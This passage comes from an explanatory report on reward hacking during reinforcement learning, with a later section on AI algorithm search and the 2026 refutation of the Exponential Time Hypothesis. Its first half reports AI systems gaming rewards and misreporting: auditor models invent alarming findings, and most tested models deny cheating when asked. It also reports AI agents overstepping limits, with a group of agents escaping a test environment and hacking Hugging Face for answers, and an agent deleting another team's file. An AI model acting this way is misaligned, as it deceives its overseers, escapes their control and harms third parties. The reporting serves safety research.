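The order of the problems also had a large effect. Going from easy problems to hard ones, as developers often do, brought on hacking sooner than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. This fits the earlier example, in which a lone cheating attempt had an advantage of 3.9 among failures and 0.9 among honest solutions.

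The researchers also used SimHack to choose better orders. They designed several by hand, simulated them, and trained the larger model on the four with the most promising results. Hacking took over 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The share of correct solutions before that point was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

These results limit what anyone can learn by examining a model before training. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues extrapolates from small samples to large ones, but it assumes that the model stays the same. Training changes the model with each batch, and runs that start from the same model can turn out very differently. SimHack has the advantage of estimating the rate of change from earlier runs.

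### Hacks outside the categories

SimHack can forecast when a known hack will spread, but not which new hack will appear. Deng and colleagues chose the two loopholes in advance and wrote the rules for detecting their use. The simulator could handle more than three categories, but somebody has to name each one and label the attempts in the small runs. If the larger model found a hack that never appeared in the small runs, there would be no data from them on how it spreads, and the labelling rules might classify it as "other".

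Such rules can miss even known hacks. In the runs with printed examples, an attempt counts as hacking only if it passes all the examples and fails every hidden test. A program that stores the examples but happens to pass one hidden test goes into the "other" category.

Models sometimes find hacks that aren't on any prepared list. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for investigations that turned up something concerning, then for identifying a behaviour they had planted. The model exploited both rewards, either by making up alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established. SimHack's categories for coding problems don't cover these hacks, which involve neither a test function nor a stored answer. Rosu and Wang got better results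 by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models that had no hidden behaviour to find.

In a more serious example from July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Knowing how often smaller models overwrite a test function would have done little to help a security team predict what these agents would do, even though the general strategy of cheating on the test was familiar.

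### Why traits spread

Forecasting unfamiliar behaviour would need a theory of what training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) attempts to provide one, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The organisation, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, developed the framework with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A trait is any characteristic of a model's behaviour that can become more or less common. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait spread, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research reports that the framework holds across different training pipelines.

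The pressures are worth separating because training can make a trait more common whether or not the trait helped. Imagine 100 attempts at a task, of which 50 succeed with an advantage of +1 and 50 fail with an advantage of −1. A certain phrase appears in 30 of the successes and 20 of the failures. Attempts with the phrase have an average advantage of +0.2 and attempts without it −0.2, so training makes the phrase more common. The phrase may have helped those attempts succeed, or it may only have accompanied good work, like the features that spread early in CHERRL. SimHack's β adds another possibility, that a trait can spread on one problem because training rewarded it on another.

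Each case needs a different remedy. If the trait itself earns reward, the developer has to fix the reward. If it only accompanies success, the reward may be sound, and the developer could break the association by adding successful examples without the trait. If it comes from other problems, removing a few of them may be enough. The developer can't tell which case applies from a chart that shows only the trait becoming more common.

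Such a theory might also apply to traits that are too rare to measure. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, considers reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get reward instead of doing things that happen to earn it. In the toy model, more diverse training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between reward-seeking taking over and failing to do so is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires diversity to rise by a roughly constant factor. One plausible reason is that a habit suited to one kind of task earns reward only on that kind, while reasoning about reward can help with all of them. If real training works like this, reward-seeking could take over even from a very low starting rate.

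The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking and applied it to versions of a model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The test uses invented documents to teach the model what its grader and another authority each prefer, then checks whose preferences the model follows. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this training, and did not reproduce the effect. One failed replication on a different model can't show which part of the training made the difference.

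### Newer models that cheat less

Reports in December 2026 suggested that the newest models reward hack less than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if stronger optimization produced more reward hacking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) included the line "The end of reward hacking?" The reported figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December.

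*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward-hacking benchmark, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The benchmark counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, and crossing a boundary as reward hacking. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

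InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If each scenario has one variant, a model makes 125 attempts and 0.8% is a single hack. Chance could easily explain the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not the gap between either figure and 50%.

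In July, five slightly older models from OpenAI and Anthropic did less well in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, with rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). OpenAI's three models showed no steady trend across versions, with 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each made 475 attempts, so these differences could be chance. The tasks and definitions differ from Gray Swan's, so the drop from 12.6% to 0.8% can't be read as progress between two OpenAI models.

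Both tests also miss any hacking their methods can't detect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models would not admit to cheating when asked. The institute found that reading a model's written reasoning didn't reveal every case either. Deng and colleagues warn that if developers penalize the hacking a monitor catches, training may favour hacking the monitor misses.

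Still, the wide gap in Gray Swan's results is strong evidence that more capable models don't always cheat more. The UK institute reached a similar view, that cheating depends heavily on training techniques, including alignment training, and not on capability alone. Developers can repair faulty rewards, remove problems that spread hacking and train models directly to respect limits. The companies at the top of the table may have done more of this.

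The results are much weaker evidence about what happens when the faults stay in place. Gray Swan compares finished products, which differ in their training data, rewards and safeguards as well as in the amount of optimization. In SimHack and CHERRL, researchers left a known fault open and kept training, and the hacking grew in most runs. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* falls between these two approaches. It gives 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check, and their hacking rates range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. It also compares two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks. R1-Zero, the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than V3.

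## Language-model search for algorithms: larger budgets or better models

Researchers use automatic scoring to search for better algorithms. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has language models repeatedly rewrite a program and builds on the versions that score best.

The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores each attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) compares the process to natural selection. The language model "mutates" some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator's scores determine which of the new ones are fit. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only the top-ranked correct programs return to the database from which the next round starts.

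Best-of-n draws every answer from the same distribution, whereas AlphaEvolve shows the model different programs in each round. Suppose a researcher can generate 1,000 proposals for speeding up a program. If all 1,000 modify the original program, the best might cut its running time by 8%. If they instead come in ten rounds of 100, with each round starting from the best program of the previous one and cutting the running time by another 5%, the final program takes 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the original time.

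The loop can also get stuck. A program only partly converted to a different method often runs slower than the one it came from, so a search that kept only the fastest programs would discard it. AlphaEvolve therefore preserves some variety. It can evolve separate populations, known as islands, or use MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

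### What deserves the credit

An improvement found this way could come from the language model, the loop, the number of proposals or the person who set up the problem. Researchers usually separate these causes with an ablation, which changes one part of the system and holds the rest fixed. To test the loop, they can show the model the original program every time, with the same total number of proposals. To test the model, they can substitute a weaker one and keep the loop unchanged.

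*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system did better than two similar ones, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets. If the three were equally good, a system chosen in advance would come first on six or more problems only about 4% of the time, so the difference probably comes from how the system searches. The same system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, but this is much weaker evidence about the search method because the budgets weren't matched.

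Human effort is harder to hold fixed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Counting only the computation in the final run would leave out all of that work.

A search can exploit gaps in its evaluator. Suppose the task is to place discs in a square without overlaps, maximising the sum of their radii. If the evaluator tolerates overlaps of a millionth to allow for rounding, the search can gain a little by overlapping every pair of neighbours by that much. If the evaluator checks only that the centre of each disc lies in the square, one enormous disc beats every valid arrangement. The first exploit refines ordinary packing, while the second is a new but worthless strategy. Dharna and colleagues give a real example of the same weakness,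 in which language models manipulated a labelling system to make their performance look better.

When a search instead returns a construction that mathematicians already know, the result is also harder to interpret here than in Go. AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, so it must have found the human corner patterns independently. A language model's training data may have included the construction. Its result counts as a discovery only if it is missing from the literature, and the clearest recent example of such a result comes from theoretical computer science.

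### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition, or clause, joins up to three true-or-false variables with "or", and any of them may be negated. For example, "A or B or not C" fails only if A and B are false and C is true. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments of true and false, so each added variable doubles the time needed to check them all.

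Cleverer algorithms take 2^(cn) steps with c below 1. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm can bring c below some fixed positive number. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds assumed the hypothesis.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was false, and Anthropic released a refutation of its own soon afterwards. Both algorithms count the assignments that satisfy a formula, which is harder than deciding whether there is one. Their running time is

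2^O(n × log log n / √log n).

The exponent divided by n now shrinks towards zero, which the hypothesis ruled out, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is 0.75n when n is 2^64, 0.5n when n is 2^256 and about 0.06n when n is 2^65,536. An algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps would still be a surprise. Brunner and colleagues show that if no such algorithm exists, most of the old lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form.

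*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, adds that the result gives nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

### How Anthropic's algorithm works

Anthropic's algorithm first gives every clause its own copy of each variable it uses. It then sorts the clauses into groups and gives each group a table, with a 1 for every setting of the group's copies that satisfies its clauses and a 0 for every other setting. Equality tests between groups, which equal 1 if two copies of a variable agree and 0 if they don't, ensure that all copies of a variable have the same value. The product of all the tables and tests is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 otherwise, so adding up these products over all settings gives the number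 of satisfying assignments.

Combining the tables is the computationally demanding step. For example, suppose four tables sit at the corners of a square, with an equality test along each diagonal. One test compares the top-left table's bit x with the bottom-right table's bit v, and the other compares the top-right table's bit y with the bottom-left table's bit u. If the algorithm merges the top two tables, the merged table needs an entry for each of the four combinations of x and y, because both tests also involve the bottom tables. Merging the left two is no better, because both tests also involve the right tables.

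*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how the algorithm gets around this. It replaces the pair of tests with two terms, R and C, that add up to twice the original. Both terms are 0 if an odd number of the four bits x, y, u and v are 1. Otherwise, in a version for single bits, R is s(x, y) × s(v, u) and C is s(x, u) × s(v, y), where s is −1 if both its bits are 1 and +1 otherwise.

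| The four bits | R | C | R + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| both pairs agree (x = v and y = u) | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| x = y and u = v, but x ≠ v | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| x = u and y = v, but x ≠ y | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| an odd number of 1s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R depends on the top row only through its sign and whether x and y are equal, so the algorithm can add up the merged top table's entries in advance and keep two totals instead of four. C allows the same reduction when the algorithm merges the columns. A different way of merging suits each term, so the algorithm can use both, and the unwanted contributions cancel when it adds the terms.

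With 30 bits on each diagonal, splitting every bit separately would produce 2^30 terms, or about a billion, which is too many. Anthropic's version for blocks of three bits needs only 2^10, or 1,024. It takes its signs from the multiplication table of the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system known since the 1840s.

The merged tables form another problem of the same kind, so the algorithm can repeat the step. Each extra level squares the number of tables the algorithm can handle and, with the best version of the identity, divides the exponent by √2. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so after ten levels the logarithm of the number of tables has grown by a factor of 1,024, while the exponent has fallen by a factor of 32, the square root of 1,024. This square-root relationship produces the √log n in the running time. The log log n comes from an extra step for formulas with many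 clauses.

### Old parts and a new method

Several of these parts are old. The extra step, called sparsification, splits a crowded formula into many formulas with fewer clauses, and researchers have used it since the late 1990s. Combining a network of tables in a well-chosen order and fast matrix multiplication, which speeds up the merging, are also established techniques. Anthropic's model added the use of a sign identity to break the equality tests into terms, with a different merging order for each term, and the recursion built on top.

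This combination goes measurably beyond the older techniques. Majdoddin writes the running time as 2^(eS), where S is the total number of bits that the tables share and trying everything gives e = 1. However many tables there are, e can't fall below about 4/9 with a single merging order, or below about 1/2 with the other established approach, which splits the whole sum into products of simple factors. With the new method, e falls towards zero as the number of tables grows. The new method has no advantage over the second approach with three tables, but with four it needs only about N^3.93 operations, where N is the number of values each connection can take, while both older approaches need at least N^4.

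By the first section's test of kind, this is a new strategy, not just a refinement. It also passes the test of human precedent, since nobody had published an algorithm that broke the hypothesis. OpenAI's model used a different method. Its algorithm, as described in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026), turns the clauses into polynomials and recovers the count by interpolation, which means reconstructing a function from its values at chosen points.

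Later work refined Anthropic's algorithm. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the algorithm was originally proved faster than the best older ones only above about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin, working with Claude models, lowered this threshold to about 2^420 by choosing better group sizes and counting computation more carefully. But he also proved that no algorithm built from the same kind of steps can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, so getting past that limit would take a new idea.

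### An advantage that testing would miss

The size of these numbers affects how a search could find such an algorithm. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's main algorithm tries every assignment when there are fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A second version does so below 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is still far more than any computer could store.

An evolutionary search that scored programs by timing them would therefore not reward these algorithms for their new idea. Their extra bookkeeping would probably make them slower than a simple exhaustive search, and the evolutionary loop would discard them. More rounds wouldn't help, because every test the evaluator could run would give the same result. Finding these algorithms requires an evaluator that can check a proof about inputs of unlimited size. Both labs produced versions of their proofs in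 Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

### What the labs disclosed

According to the statement accompanying Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The site hosting the paper labels the text as primarily AI-generated and says that people understand some parts of it.

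Fourteen million tokens is roughly ten million words, or about a hundred long books. The statement omits the number of runs and whether the total includes failed ones. If one run in a hundred succeeds and each uses 14 million tokens, a success takes an average of 1.4 billion tokens. The statement also omits the computation used to train the model.

The closest thing to a record of OpenAI's attempts concerns an earlier release, on 6 October, of solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10% of the problems given to it. If both figures count problems in the same way, it had tried more than 3,700. A company that tries thousands of problems can expect some spectacular successes even when its chance of solving each one is low, so famous successes are weak evidence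 of how high that chance is.

Two labs independently refuted the hypothesis within weeks, which makes pure luck less likely. If each had only a 1% chance, both would succeed about once in 10,000 times. But this doesn't show whether they succeeded because their models had improved, because they let the models work for longer, or both.

The chess data include each engine's top move at every smaller budget, but the published account of the 3-SAT algorithm describes only one success by one model. That success shows that an AI system found a new method, but it doesn't establish whether the same model would have failed with 1 million tokens, or whether an older model would have failed with 14 million, so it can't show that extra search was the cause.

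Human researchers soon found simpler proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted one within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes Mazor and Pass's statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively. These proofs make the discovery look easier than it was, because the researchers already knew that the hypothesis was false and had working algorithms to study. The original search could have used its whole budget on attempts to prove the hypothesis true.

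### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate the effect of a larger budget from that of a better model, researchers could run the same model at several budgets and several models at the same budget. "Budget" here means the computation used on the problem. Better models usually take more computation to train, but that training happens before anyone chooses the problem.

Each combination needs many runs, because a single success or failure reveals little about the odds. Suppose an older model finds the method in 1 run out of 10,000, a newer one finds it in 1 out of 10, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one success is then:

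| Runs | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Whether the discovery seems to need the newer model depends on the budget for the comparison. Researchers who could afford only ten runs would conclude that the newer model was necessary, but with 100,000 runs they would find that the older model could make the discovery too, at a far higher price. If a model's success rate at large budgets rose faster than this formula predicts, that would suggest its runs were building on partial results, not just adding more chances to succeed.

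The experiment would have to measure budgets in computation as well as tokens, since a larger model usually uses more computation per token. It would also need models without internet access that were trained before October 2026, since later training data could include the answer.

At 14 million tokens a run, 1,000 runs would take 14 billion, and a weak model might still score zero every time. The comparison would take fewer tokens if it measured partial results. For instance, researchers could ask each model to beat N^4 on the four-table problem, which already requires going beyond the two older approaches. If a model's success rate on this task rose steadily with its budget, that would be an early sign that the model might find the full refutation, even before any run had done so.
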